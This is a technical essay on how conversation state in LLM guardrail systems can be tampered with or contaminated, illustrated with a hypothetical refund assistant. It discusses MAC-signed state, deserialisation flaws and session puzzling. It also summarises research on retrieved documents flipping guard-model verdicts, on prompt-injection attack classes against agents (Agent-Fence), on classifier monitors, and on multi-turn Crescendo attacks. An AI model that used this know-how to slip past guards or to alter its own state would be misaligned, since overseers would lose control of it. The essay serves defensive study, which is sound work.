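Microsoft's web framework ASP.NET includes an integrity check of this kind. Its Web Forms pages store the state of their controls in a hidden field named ViewState, which the browser sends back when the user submits the form. The server adds a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short value that it computes from the data and a secret key. When the form comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the form if the two differ. Since version 4.5.2 of the .NET Framework, released in 2014, ASP.NET has ignored the setting that once let developers turn this check off.

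The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, because an attacker who has the key can compute a valid code for any data. In February 2025 Microsoft reported attacks on sites whose developers had copied their keys from public sources, such as code repositories, and said it had found more than 3,000 publicly available keys.

### What a signature proves

Let s be the conversation state and K the server's secret key. The server sends the client s together with

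t = MAC(K, s)

The client later returns a state s′ with the code t, and the server accepts s′ only if MAC(K, s′) = t. A digital signature can also show that the server issued the state, but unlike a MAC, it uses one key for signing and another for checking.

If the code is valid, the server can be confident that a holder of K issued exactly this state. That is enough to stop a customer from raising `refund_limit` from 100 to 1,000 in her browser. The code should cover the whole history in order, because if each message had its own code, a client could drop or rearrange messages without invalidating any of the codes.

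A valid code does not prove that the state is current. Suppose the shop signs the state after every turn, and `risk_score` is 0.1 after turn 3 and 0.6 after turn 6. If the client returns the state from turn 3 with its next message, the code is valid because the shop issued that state, and the score drops back to 0.1. An old state could also erase the record of a refund the shop has already paid.

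To prevent this, the server can include more in the code:

t = MAC(K, user ‖ session ‖ n ‖ s)

Here ‖ joins the values and keeps the boundaries between them clear, and n is a counter that increases every turn. The client returns n along with s, but the server takes the user and session from its own login records, so a state issued to one customer fails in another's session. ASP.NET similarly lets developers tie ViewState to a user. The server also stores the latest n for each session and rejects any other. It has to check and advance the counter atomically, or two simultaneous requests could both use the same state. An expiry time is simpler than a counter, but old states stay usable until they expire.

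The counter causes a problem when a reply gets lost on its way to the browser. The browser still has the previous state, which the shop will now refuse. The shop can recover by resending the newest state, but only if it has kept a copy, and then it might as well store the conversation itself.

A signature also doesn't show that the state was clean when the server signed it. If a number in the courier's remark ends up as `refund_limit` on turn 3, the shop still signs the wrong limit. A valid and current code lets a value keep the trust level T(v), from the definition of contamination, that it had when it left the server. Signing doesn't raise that level, so it doesn't endorse the value. The signed context tokens on IBM's platform can avoid this problem if the application signs only values it has just looked up in a reliable source, because conversation text then doesn't affect them.

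Signing does not hide the state either. A customer who could read `risk_score` in her browser would know how close she was to the 0.7 threshold at which the shop hands the session to a person. Encrypting the state would prevent her from reading the score.

### Keeping the conversation on the server

NeMo Guardrails can store Colang 1.0 conversations as threads, so the client sends only its latest message and a `thread_id`. The client then can't rewrite the stored history. According to NVIDIA, threads do not work in streaming mode, and the server keeps them until someone deletes them.

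NVIDIA requires a thread identifier to have between 16 and 255 characters, but a long identifier can still be easy to guess. The shop should generate identifiers at random and check that each one belongs to the logged-in customer. Server-side threads do not protect the `context` field, which a caller can still fill in on every request. The shop would need a rule that only the login service may set `user_auth`.

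### Loading a saved state

Whether a state comes from a client or from the server's own database, the program has to *deserialise* it, which means turning the saved bytes back into usable objects. Some formats can produce only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. Others can rebuild almost any object in the programming language, and rebuilding certain objects runs code. With such a format, an altered state could take control of the server before any rail had examined it, which would do much more damage than a wrong refund limit.

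Public advisories describe several flaws of this kind in LangChain and LangGraph. Three concern how LangGraph loads checkpoints: *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) and *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) covers LangGraph's cache, and its *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) covers LangChain functions that prepare objects for storage. GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) gives the severity and the fix for the flaw GitLab describes.

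| Advisory | Affected component | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5, November 2025 | LangGraph's default checkpoint serialiser | High (7.4) | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-68664, December 2025 | LangChain's `dumps()` and `dumpd()` functions | Critical (9.3) | LangChain core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9, February 2026 | LangGraph's caching layer | Medium (6.6) | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
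| CVE-2026-28277, March 2026 | LangGraph's loading of checkpoints in the msgpack format | Moderate | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775, June 2026 | LangGraph's loading of checkpoints in the JSON format | Medium (6.8) | Affects 4.1.0 and earlier |

The 7.4 comes from a newer version of the scoring system than the other scores, so small differences between them mean little. The access an attacker needs matters more. GitLab describes CVE-2026-28277 as a "post-exploitation" issue because the attacker must already be able to write to the stored checkpoints. The November 2025 flaw could affect applications that save untrusted or user-supplied data in checkpoints, as most chat applications presumably do. According to OSV, the fix restricts the loader to an approved list of object types.

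A signature can help only if the server checks it before deserialising anything, and the server still needs a safe loader. In the ViewState attacks that used copied keys, the altered data passed the integrity check, and the server rebuilt the attackers' objects and ran their code. If the format had allowed only text, numbers and lists, attackers with a leaked key could still have forged values, but loading them would not have run code.

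## User input that ends up in shared variables

Suppose the shop keeps its conversations on its own server, so no browser can edit `user_auth` or `refund_limit` directly. The customer still influences what the runtime stores, because much of it comes from what she types. For example, a flow that needs her order number has to extract it from her message.

### From a message to a variable

The simplest way for user input to reach a shared variable is for a flow to copy the text into it. In one of NVIDIA's Colang 2.0 examples, a flow waits for the user to finish speaking and puts the transcript into a global variable, and another flow then has the bot repeat it. A developer who sees a variable called `$transcript` is unlikely to think the system computed its contents.

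Form filling adds a question and a data type. Rasa, a company that makes software for building assistants, calls stored values *slots*. According to Rasa's *Slots*, a slot can hold text, a number, a true-or-false value, or one of a fixed list of options. The developer can add a validation rule, such as a pattern for phone numbers, and the assistant will not continue until the user gives a value that passes. Rasa describes these rules as checks of "technical correctness", so a correctly written phone number can pass even if it belongs to somebody else.

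In intent classification, a model assigns the user's message a short label, and flows respond to that label. The sample prompt in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* ends with the user's latest words, and the runtime takes the first line of the model's answer as the label. The label is an event, but a flow that responds to it can easily set a variable. If the shop had a flow that started on the label "confirm identity" and set `$user_auth` to true, the classifier would in effect be setting the login flag.

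A developer can also ask the model for a value directly, using Colang's `...` operator. NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values* shows how it can extract a name, a list of menu items and two cities from ordinary sentences. In Colang 1.0, the instruction to the model is a comment above the assignment, so rewording that comment can change what the program does.

Extraction often involves interpretation. In one of NVIDIA's sample conversations, a user asks for the largest prime factor of 1024, is told it is 2, and then asks "And its square root?" The bot answers 32, the square root of 1024, though "its" could just as well have meant 2. The instruction can also include other variables, as when a model summarises order details it extracted earlier. Any misreading in those details then carries over into the summary.

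NVIDIA's examples use this operator only for information a user would know, but a developer could also use it to get a judgement, such as whether the customer has proved her identity.

### The user as part-author

Whether the model labels, extracts or judges, the stored value x comes from

x = M(p, h, u)

where M is the model, p the developer's instruction, h the conversation so far and u the latest message. The developer writes p. The user writes u and a good part of h, so she is a partial author of x. By the rule that a value deserves no more trust than its least trusted source, T(x) can be no higher than the trust the shop gives the user.

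A copied sentence still reads like something a customer wrote, but a value such as `true` or `damaged_item` looks like a result, even when user input influenced it. One of the system's own components produced the value in a format the developer chose, so nothing about it would cause a rail that reads it later to treat it differently from a database result.

Data types help because a true-or-false variable, unlike free text, can't hold instructions for another model to read. But the user can still influence which value the model picks, and for `user_auth` that value decides whether the account opens.

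A shared variable can end up with the wrong value even when the user answers honestly. In *LLM mapping as fallback for slot mappings*, a thread on Rasa's forum, a developer reported that an LLM-based method failed to fill a yes-or-no slot when users answered with just "yes" or "no". The developer then put an intent classifier in front of it, and in tests the assistant sometimes stored the wrong value, especially for longer answers, even ones as clear as "yes i am sober". This is one person's experience with one configuration.

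### register_globals

Programmers have long been wary of *global mutable state*, meaning values that any part of a program can read and change. To know what such a variable contains, a programmer has to know which code ran earlier and in what order. If a security check reads the variable, a careless write anywhere in the program can make the check unreliable.

The best-known example is `register_globals`, a setting in the web programming language PHP that turned form fields, cookies and other outside values into global variables of the same name. This was convenient because a form field called `city` was available in the script as `$city`.

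The PHP Group's *PHP 4.1.0 Release Announcement*, from December 2001, explains the danger with a few lines of code. A script calls a login function and sets `$authenticated` to true if the login succeeds, but no line sets it to false. A visitor could therefore send a form field called `authenticated`, and the variable would be true even if the login failed. The script was written as if only its own code could set the variable, but the setting let visitors set it too.

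Careful developers avoided the problem by setting `$authenticated` to false at the top of the script. The PHP Group acknowledged that secure code was possible but thought the language made insecure code too easy to write. PHP developer Zeev Suraski announced the release on a security mailing list in *[Security] PHP 4.1.0 available*, describing the remedy as an input interface that encourages secure code. The interface consisted of seven arrays that sorted values by origin, so a script had to use `$_GET["name"]` to read `name` from the web address.

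With the arrays, a developer has to write a line of code to copy user input into `$authenticated`, and a reviewer can see that line. The values themselves are no more reliable than before, because a visitor can still put anything in `$_GET`.

PHP took more than ten years to remove the old behaviour. In 2001 the PHP Group had no plans to remove the setting, because most existing PHP code depended on it. Version 4.2.0 turned it off by default for new installations in 2002, while existing ones kept the value in their configuration files. According to InfoQ's *PHP 5.4* (2012), the developers deprecated the setting in 2009 and removed it in version 5.4 in 2012.

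Colang 1.0 only partly resembles old PHP, because it doesn't turn a user's words into variables unless a developer writes a line that does so. The `context` object that a calling application can send is a closer parallel, since the caller chooses both names and values. User text resembles the PHP case in that flows read `$user_auth` the same way whether a login service or a model set it. MITRE's *CWE-501* covers the general flaw of mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure. MITRE warns that programmers will then lose track of which values have been validated.

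### Session puzzling

Moving data to the server does not prevent a related flaw, in which the server itself writes the misleading value. OWASP, a web security non-profit, calls this flaw *session variable overloading* or *session puzzling*, and its *Testing for Session puzzling (OTG-SESS-008)* defines it as using the same session variable for more than one purpose.

OWASP's example is a password recovery page that asks for a username or email address and stores it in the session for the next step. Pages with private data check for a login by looking for a username in the session, because the login page normally stores one there. A visitor who enters a username on the recovery page can therefore open the private pages without a password. OWASP recommends using each session variable for a single, consistent purpose.

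The refund assistant could develop the same fault by accident. Suppose one developer writes a parcel-tracking flow that saves the customer's typed email address as `customer_email`. Another developer's login flow saves the confirmed address under the same name, and the account flow treats any address there as confirmed. Each flow passes its own tests, and the fault appears only when a customer tracks a parcel before opening her account. OWASP says finding such faults from outside takes some luck, and recommends reviewing the source code. Storing the two addresses in separate variables, `typed_email` and `confirmed_email`, would remove the ambiguity.

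A large incident in 2026 involved a similar confusion between the email address a user supplied and the one on the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. The system did not properly check that the two addresses matched, so it sent password reset links to strangers. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* cites a filing in Maine that puts the number of people affected at 20,225, and says the breach began on 17 April and came to light on 31 May.

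Gizmodo describes hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta says the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate code path. Neither mentions a contaminated guardrail variable, so the case is only a parallel. Still, the planned fix, which is to compare the supplied address with the account record before sending anything, would also suit the refund assistant.

### Two ways to set `user_auth`

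In one version of the shop, only the login service can write `user_auth`. In another, while `user_auth` is false, a flow asks the model after each message whether the customer has proved her identity and stores the answer in `user_auth`. A customer who has not logged in claims she logged in a minute ago and asks for a refund for a broken lamp.

In the version with the login service, her message leaves `user_auth` unchanged, so the flow reads "false" and sends her to the login page. If she was telling the truth about logging in somewhere else, she spends a few seconds logging in again.

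In the other version, the model may well accept her claim, since nothing in the conversation contradicts it. `user_auth` then becomes true and a tool fetches the order. Her 40-euro refund is below the `refund_limit` of 100, and `risk_score` is low because a polite complaint about a lamp isn't suspicious, so the assistant issues the refund. Every check after the first worked correctly but depended on her word. If the shop sends refunds only to the card that paid, a stranger would gain little money but would still see another customer's order.

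A more accurate model would reduce the problem. Let q be the chance that the model wrongly answers "true" to one message. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2 per cent and n at 20, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 33 per cent, and one is enough because the value stays. Real attempts would not be independent. A persistent customer could learn from her failures, and the shop could limit how often she tries. In the version with the login service, rewording her messages does not help. Even a perfect reader of conversations could not tell whether she logged in, because that depends on the login service's records.

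Some platforms let developers make this distinction explicit. In Rasa, a slot with a *controlled* mapping takes its value from a custom action, a button or a step in a flow. The documentation gives `is_logged_in` as an example. By default, if a slot has no stated mapping, the language model may fill it at any point in the conversation, even when the assistant has not asked for it. Rasa also warns that combining a controlled mapping with other kinds lets a model fill the slot.

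Salesforce uses a similar arrangement in a sample app for a resort. According to its *Control Agent Access and Decision Making with Variables and Filters* (2025), an action called Verify Customer sets the variable `IsCustomerVerified`, and a filter makes booking and schedule actions available only if the variable is true. The sample also instructs the model to check the variable, but the filter works even if the model ignores that instruction. Salesforce's *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters* describes a filter that hides the action for issuing a credit unless the customer's lifetime value is at least $25,000 and the customer has not already received a credit. While the action is hidden, a customer can't persuade the agent to use it.

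AWS goes a step further and takes the user's identity from outside the conversation when it makes the decision. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a sample rule permits a refund only if the user's login token carries the name "John" and the amount is below $500. The limit is part of the rule, so there is no `refund_limit` variable to overwrite. The amount and order number still come from the tool call, as AWS's example request shows, and the conversation can influence both. The rule caps the amount, but something else, probably the refund tool, has to confirm that the order belongs to the user.

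### One "Yes" for two questions

Shared state can also cause failures when everyone is acting in good faith. A user's report on the community forum of Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for workplaces, may be an example, though no published diagnosis accompanies it.

*Bug with buttons and consent/context bleed* (Joel.Matias, 2025) describes a test of a plugin that resets an employee's multi-factor authentication, the second check at login. The plugin asks for confirmation before it acts. The testers ignored that question and chose to clear the conversation's context, which brought up a second confirmation question. When they pressed "Yes", the assistant cleared the context and also went ahead with the plugin. The same thing happened when they cancelled the plugin request first.

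A community manager replied two days later that the problem was hard to debug from the forum and suggested contacting support. The cause could be one shared confirmation variable, a pending request that survived the clearing, or something else. Joel.Matias also mentioned that, on another instance, the assistant could still recall information after a tester cleared the context.

Whatever the cause, the symptom resembles session puzzling, because one answer is used for two purposes. As a precaution, the refund assistant could store the customer's "yes" with the question it answered, the order and the amount, and the payment flow could accept only a confirmation that matches all three. Cancelling a request should also delete its pending question.

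### What ordinary dialogue needs

Conversation still depends on shared variables. A customer who has given her order number expects the assistant to remember it when she moves from tracking to refunds. Some assistants combine two dialogue systems, and Rasa recommends that the two share basic profile values, including whether the user has logged in. Otherwise, each system would have to check the login status separately, and their copies of the login flag could differ.

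Many uses of user input in shared variables carry little risk. In an example from *Slot Types and Examples*, by the call centre software maker NICE CXone, a bot asks what the customer would like to be called and uses the answer for the rest of the conversation. The customer knows the right answer and will notice at once if the bot gets it wrong. Older versions of Rasa also let developers store a value, such as the user's age, that the assistant ignores when it predicts its next action.

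For the refund assistant, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Value | May the customer's words set it? | What keeps the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred name or language | Yes | Mistakes show up in the next reply |
| Description of the damage | Yes, as her claim | The refund flow does not treat it as proof |
| Order number | Yes, for looking up the order | The order system checks that the order is hers |
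| Requested amount | Yes | A limit from another source caps it |
| `user_auth` | Only from true to false | The login service alone can set it to true |
| `refund_limit` | No | The developer sets it |

The entry for `user_auth` allows a change in one direction so that a customer who writes that someone else is using her account can lock it. If a model misreads her, she only has to log in again. A value that all customers share should not allow this, because one person could then lock everyone out.

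These ratings depend on which flows read the value, which can change after the developer assesses it. The preferred name in NICE CXone's example can end up in the customer's permanent record. If someone later writes a flow that verifies callers by matching their name against that record, a previously harmless value becomes a credential, even though the code that stores it hasn't changed.

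## Tool outputs and retrieved documents that enter state

Besides the customer's messages, the refund assistant reads text by people who never took part in the conversation. An order lookup can return a courier's note, and a search of the shop's help pages can return advice from someone who left the company years ago. These people probably didn't expect a language model to read what they wrote.

### How the text gets in

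A model that uses tools usually does not run them itself. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the model replies with the name of a tool, the arguments and an identifier. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the message list under the same identifier, and sends the list back to the model. It sends the list again on later turns, so the model rereads the result with every request until the application shortens the history.

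A tool's result can also go into variables. According to NVIDIA, an action in NeMo Guardrails can return a dictionary of context updates in addition to the value that a flow assigns to a variable such as `$order`. These updates can change other variables that the flow doesn't name, so a reviewer who reads only the flow might see just one of several writes.

Retrieved passages have their own variable, `relevant_chunks`. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a model receives passages from a document collection along with the question. NVIDIA's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes two ways to set this up. The application can search for the passages and send them in a context message, or the runtime can search a knowledge base the developer has configured. In NVIDIA's example, an employee asks how many vacation days she has, and the bot's answer changes from up to two weeks to 20 days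 when it receives the right passage from the company handbook.

In that example, the passage is supposed to change the answer. But the variable is called `relevant_chunks` however the passage arrived, so the name doesn't show whether the text a check reads came from the company's handbook or from whoever sent the request.

The same text may also reach a *guard model*, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. This happens when an application joins the passages to the customer's question before calling the guard, or when the guard receives the whole transcript.

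### Three effects of one remark

A courier's remark can therefore affect the refund assistant in three different ways, and each needs a different repair.

| What the remark changes | Example | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The main model's behaviour | The model treats the remark as a reason to offer a larger refund | A rail that blocks the reply or the proposed payment |
| A stored value | An action picks a number out of the remark and saves it as `refund_limit` | Resetting the variable and everything computed from it |
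| The guard's verdict | The guard reads the remark next to a threatening message from the customer and passes the message as safe | Running the guard again without the remark |

A changed verdict affects only one message unless the runtime stores it. If the verdict feeds `risk_score`, a mistaken "safe" verdict leaves the score too low for the rest of the session. Some documents can also add memories that remain after the session ends.

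Prompt injection is the usual worry with outside text, but a guard's verdict can change even if the text contains no instructions.

### Harmless documents that flip a guard's verdict

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. The researchers gave ordinary Wikipedia passages to five guard models. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which Meta built for safety classification. The other two were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, general OpenAI models that the researchers prompted to act as guard classifiers.

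The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, a keyword search picked the five most relevant of about 28 million Wikipedia passages, and a standard template joined them to the query. Each guard then judged the query with and without the passages. If g(x) is the guard's verdict on query x, and x⁺ is the same query with documents added, then

flip rate = (number of queries with g(x) ≠ g(x⁺)) / (number of queries)

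The flip rate measures consistency and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Every query was harmful, so the researchers knew the right answer for the input checks and could also count how many flips went from right to wrong.

For the output checks, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries with documents. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its documents. Because the answer stayed the same and the guards ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, the documents are the likely cause of any change in a guard's judgment.

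| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, lowest to highest guard | 3 to 24% | 5 to 15% |
| Mean flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64%, in a hand-labelled sample of 150 |
| Least consistent guard | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-20B |

Llama Guard 4 did worst on inputs. Its verdict changed on 24 per cent of the harmful queries when the documents were included. It caught roughly 22 in every 100 harmful queries without the documents but missed them once the documents were added, and the reverse happened for about 2 in 100.

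On outputs, however, Llama Guard 4 was the most consistent of the three Llama Guards, while gpt-oss-20B fell from second-best on inputs to last. So a company that tests a guard on customers' messages can't assume the results also hold for the assistant's replies.

The 64 per cent figure for outputs is less certain than the one for inputs because it is based on a sample of 30 flips per guard. Only a third of the flips sampled for Llama Guard 3 made the verdict wrong, so in that small sample the documents corrected more verdicts than they made wrong.

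She and colleagues then changed the documents to see what caused the flips. The amount of text mattered little. As an output guard, gpt-oss-20B flipped on 12.4 per cent of answers with one document and 15.5 per cent with eight, and the rates for most of the other output guards rose by about a point. Irrelevant passages also caused flips. Four of the five output guards were slightly more consistent with random passages than with relevant ones, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but Llama Guard 4 flipped more often on inputs when the passages were random. Switching to a search method that matches texts by meaning lowered most of the rates, but many flips remained.

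In a test with 1,569 harmless queries, input guards flipped their verdicts on about 14 per cent, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. The documents seem to push verdicts towards "safe", which helps with harmless questions and hurts with harmful ones. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input gets complicated, but they did not test which explanation is right.

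The study tested two remedies. Setting gpt-oss-120B to reason at length reduced its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, and slowed it considerably. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about a fifth of cases. The second remedy, a new prompt telling the guard to ignore retrieved documents, lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But for four of the five input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong.

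A later method, *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026), may do better. It analyses how the parts of a long text relate to each other, and Zhang and Wan report that this helps a range of guard models catch harmful content in long inputs with fewer false alarms. But length is only part of the problem, since many verdicts flipped after a single document.

The simplest remedy is to have the guard read only the customer's question, as in the study's baseline. The runtime then has to keep the question and the documents in separate fields, and another component has to check the documents. The findings apply most directly to applications that merge the two into one message. Newer guards may be steadier than these five, but a team could easily check by measuring the flip rate, which requires no labels.

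### What a guard should see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two safeguards for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A probe scans tool outputs before the main model reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control. A classifier decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the system strips out tool outputs and the agent's own explanations. Text from a tool can still lead the agent to propose a bad action, but it can't directly influence the classifier's decision on whether to allow it.

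When Anthropic left the stripped text in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had approved. The deployed version missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. None of these figures measures resistance to injected text.

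Anthropic acknowledges that hiding tool results from the classifier has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query result or made it up.

There is also evidence that a guard can fail because it is given too little information. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) covers 24 cases in which a normally cautious step, such as logging a problem and waiting for staff, does harm because circumstances have changed. The paper reports that guards judging the action alone miss these harmful steps. A judge given both the action and the current state caught all 24 and allowed all 24 correct interventions. A different model in the same role also caught all 24 but wrongly blocked one correct intervention. The sample is small, but the result is easy to explain because nothing in the action itself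 shows that waiting has become dangerous.

The refund assistant's guard should probably see only selected parts of the state. These could include the proposed payment, `user_auth`, `refund_limit` and the order total from the shop's database, but not the courier's remark. This works only if those values haven't been tampered with. An agent that reads outside text can also write to its own state, so that text could lead it to change them.

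### Eight agent architectures with one model

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often untrusted text crosses a trust boundary anywhere in an agent. It defined 14 classes of attack. Several enter through material the agent reads, such as poisoned documents and search results. Others target stored state, the agent's plan, its choice of tools, its messages to other agents, or its record of who may authorise what. One class, "denial of wallet", runs up the operator's bill.

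All eight agents used the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and worked on the same 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several sources. Each question became a conversation in which the agent planned, found sources, answered, cited its evidence and dealt with follow-ups. The attack text arrived gradually through channels the agent would normally read, and the researchers never reset the agent's state between turns.

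Puppala and colleagues looked for failures in what the agent did, as recorded in a log of its messages, tool calls, and reads and writes to memory. A run counted as a break if the log showed at least one of these:

- a call to a forbidden tool, or one that exceeded the budget
- tool arguments that violated a policy, such as a spending cap
- an action under the wrong identity, or on the word of someone without the authority to order it
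- a write to state that broke a rule, such as a changed goal
- a wrong answer that the log could link to the attack text

The link in the last item keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count, since a model of this size gets some questions wrong even without interference. Software labelled the clear cases, and two reviewers independently labelled the ambiguous ones. On a sample of a fifth of the runs, the reviewers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

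| Architecture | Mean break rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0.51 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 |

Given the same questions, the same model broke about 75% more often inside AutoGPT than inside LangGraph, so the difference must come from the software around the model. Puppala and colleagues attribute it to wider access to tools, more retries, and weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. When they repeated part of the experiment with another model, the rates changed but the differences between architectures persisted.

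This is good evidence that architecture matters, but not that it matters more than the model, because the researchers did not vary the model as systematically. A stronger model might lower all eight rates by more than the gap between the best and worst designs. LangGraph's 0.29 is still high for a system that can spend money. That rate also excludes flaws like those in how LangGraph loads saved checkpoints, because the attackers in the study had no access to the infrastructure.

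An "architecture" also combines many choices, and stored state is only one of them. The best evidence on state comes from a smaller experiment with two of the agents. Turning off lasting writes to memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35 per cent. Broader permissions or larger budgets hardly affected these attacks, changing the break rate for poisoned documents by less than 0.10, but they raised the rate for attacks on delegation between agents from 0.18 to 0.46. A tighter budget would therefore probably do little to protect an agent from a poisoned document.

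Writes to state accounted for 31 per cent of all rule violations, the largest share of any category. This is the study's closest measure of contamination, though none of the eight systems is a guardrail runtime.

The averages for individual attack classes are less reliable. Puppala and colleagues report an average success rate of 0.47 for poisoned documents and below 0.20 for direct prompt injection. But they also mark direct prompt injection as succeeding in at least 30 per cent of runs on all eight architectures, and the two figures for direct prompt injection can't both be true.

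### Rails before and after a tool runs

NVIDIA calls the rails for retrieved passages *retrieval rails* and those for tool calls *execution rails*. The protection a developer gets without writing any rules depends on the engine.

LLMRails, the default engine, does very little checking of tool results. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that input rails do not examine tool messages and that tool results are "trusted by default". In NVIDIA's demonstration, a customer lookup returns a violent phrase instead of the customer's identifier. The phrase appears in the bot's answer when only input rails are used, but the bot refuses to answer when output rails are added.

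NVIDIA strongly recommends output rails for this reason. They help when bad text appears in the reply, but not when a tool result has changed `refund_limit` and the reply is harmless. Developers can write execution rails in Colang that run before and after an action, and such a rail could compare the limit with a fixed maximum.

IORails, the stateless engine, has two built-in tool rails, which NVIDIA still calls experimental. One checks each tool call the model proposes before the application sees it. The tool must be on the list declared by the developer or the application, and the arguments must match the tool's schema, which defines the fields and types it accepts. If the shop's payment tool requires a number and the model supplies a sentence, the rail blocks the call. The rail would still allow a payment of 90 euros for the wrong order, because it checks only the form of the arguments.

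The other rail runs when the application sends the result back. It checks that the result has the identifier of an earlier tool call, that no other result in that turn uses the same identifier, and that the tool's name matches. It also checks that the content is text or a list of content blocks. NVIDIA says the rail doesn't check whether that content is safe, so the courier's remark passes regardless of what it contains.

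Both rails block the request when they find a violation or can't read the data. But if a developer misspells the name of a tool rail in the configuration, the library falls back to LLMRails unless the developer has disabled the fallback. Neither tool rail then runs, and LLMRails treats tool results as trusted.

Another rail, described in NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*, searches the model's output for patterns typical of Python code, database commands, page templates and web scripts. It can reject the whole reply or remove the matching text, which is useful if another program will run what the model writes. The rail would not flag a `refund_limit` of 1,000, because that matches none of these patterns.

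An agent may call several tools before it answers, so it also matters when the rails run. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component for LangChain agents that runs input rails before every model call and output rails after it, including calls between tool steps. A bad reply in the middle of a task is then less likely to trigger another tool call before any rail runs. A developer should still test whether the input rails receive the tool's text or only the user's message.

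### What a content check can't establish

A content check is a function of the value alone. Let c be such a check, and suppose the value 100 could come from the developer's settings or from a number in the courier's remark. Then

c(100 from the settings) = c(100 from the remark)

because c receives only the 100. A better classifier doesn't change this. If the decision requires a value that the developer set, the runtime needs information that the value doesn't contain.

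The identifier on a tool result shows only that the result matches a tool call in the same request. The application sends both the call and the result, so a client that controls the message list can invent a matching pair. NVIDIA describes the check as one of "intra-request consistency, not server-verified provenance". Even in a genuine result, the same identifier covers both the courier's words and the database fields.

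Fact-checking has a similar limit. A rail that compares the bot's answer with `relevant_chunks` will give a good score to an answer that repeats an error in the retrieved passage.

Content checks can still limit the damage. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* advises developers to validate what external services return against the expected content and format. If the shop enforces a rule that `refund_limit` may never exceed 100, no write can raise the limit above that, though a bad write can still lower it. A range check is useless for `user_auth` because both possible values are legitimate, so it matters more where the value came from.

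NVIDIA's guidelines also recommend logging each external call, its result and how the result went back into the prompt. Such a log would help an investigator trace a wrong limit to the courier's remark, but only after the payment. To stop the payment, the flow needs the limit's origin when it decides whether to pay. Research designs such as FIDES and CaMeL therefore carry each value's origin along with the data.

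A small shop can partly protect itself by splitting each tool result as it arrives. Its order tool could write the total from the database to `order_total` and the courier's notes to `order_notes`, and the payment flow could check refunds only against `order_total`. The model would still read the notes and might propose too large a refund because of them, but the flow would reject any amount above what the customer had paid.

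## Earlier turns that change later verdicts

Suppose the lamp cost 95 euros, and the payment flow compares each refund request with `order_total` and `refund_limit`. The customer asks for 40 euros because of a scratch, then 40 for a missing bulb, then 40 for late delivery. The checks work as written and approve each request because it is below both limits. They don't add up the payments, so the shop refunds 120 euros on a 95-euro lamp.

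The shop can fix this exactly by storing a running total for the order. A runtime has to estimate what a customer has learned from a conversation, or how far a model has moved from its original rules, because neither has an exact total to store. The estimate then becomes another stored value that earlier turns can influence.

### How acceptable messages add up

Some harms arise only from several messages combined, so a stateless rail can't detect them. Mishra and colleagues describe five types. In *fragmentation*, a user collects the parts of a forbidden procedure from separate answers. *Aggregation leakage* is the privacy version, in which enough harmless facts about a person together identify her. In *behavioural conditioning*, the model's refusals weaken over the session. *Intent drift* is a gradual change in the conversation's purpose, and *context poisoning* is misleading text in the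 history that affects later replies. Mishra and colleagues have not yet tested whether annotators can reliably tell the five apart.

The model itself contributes to the problem because it writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it has just answered several borderline questions, it may be more likely to answer another.

Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack they named Crescendo. They reported that it worked against leading chatbots of the time, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, even though most individual messages looked harmless. Those models are now several generations old.

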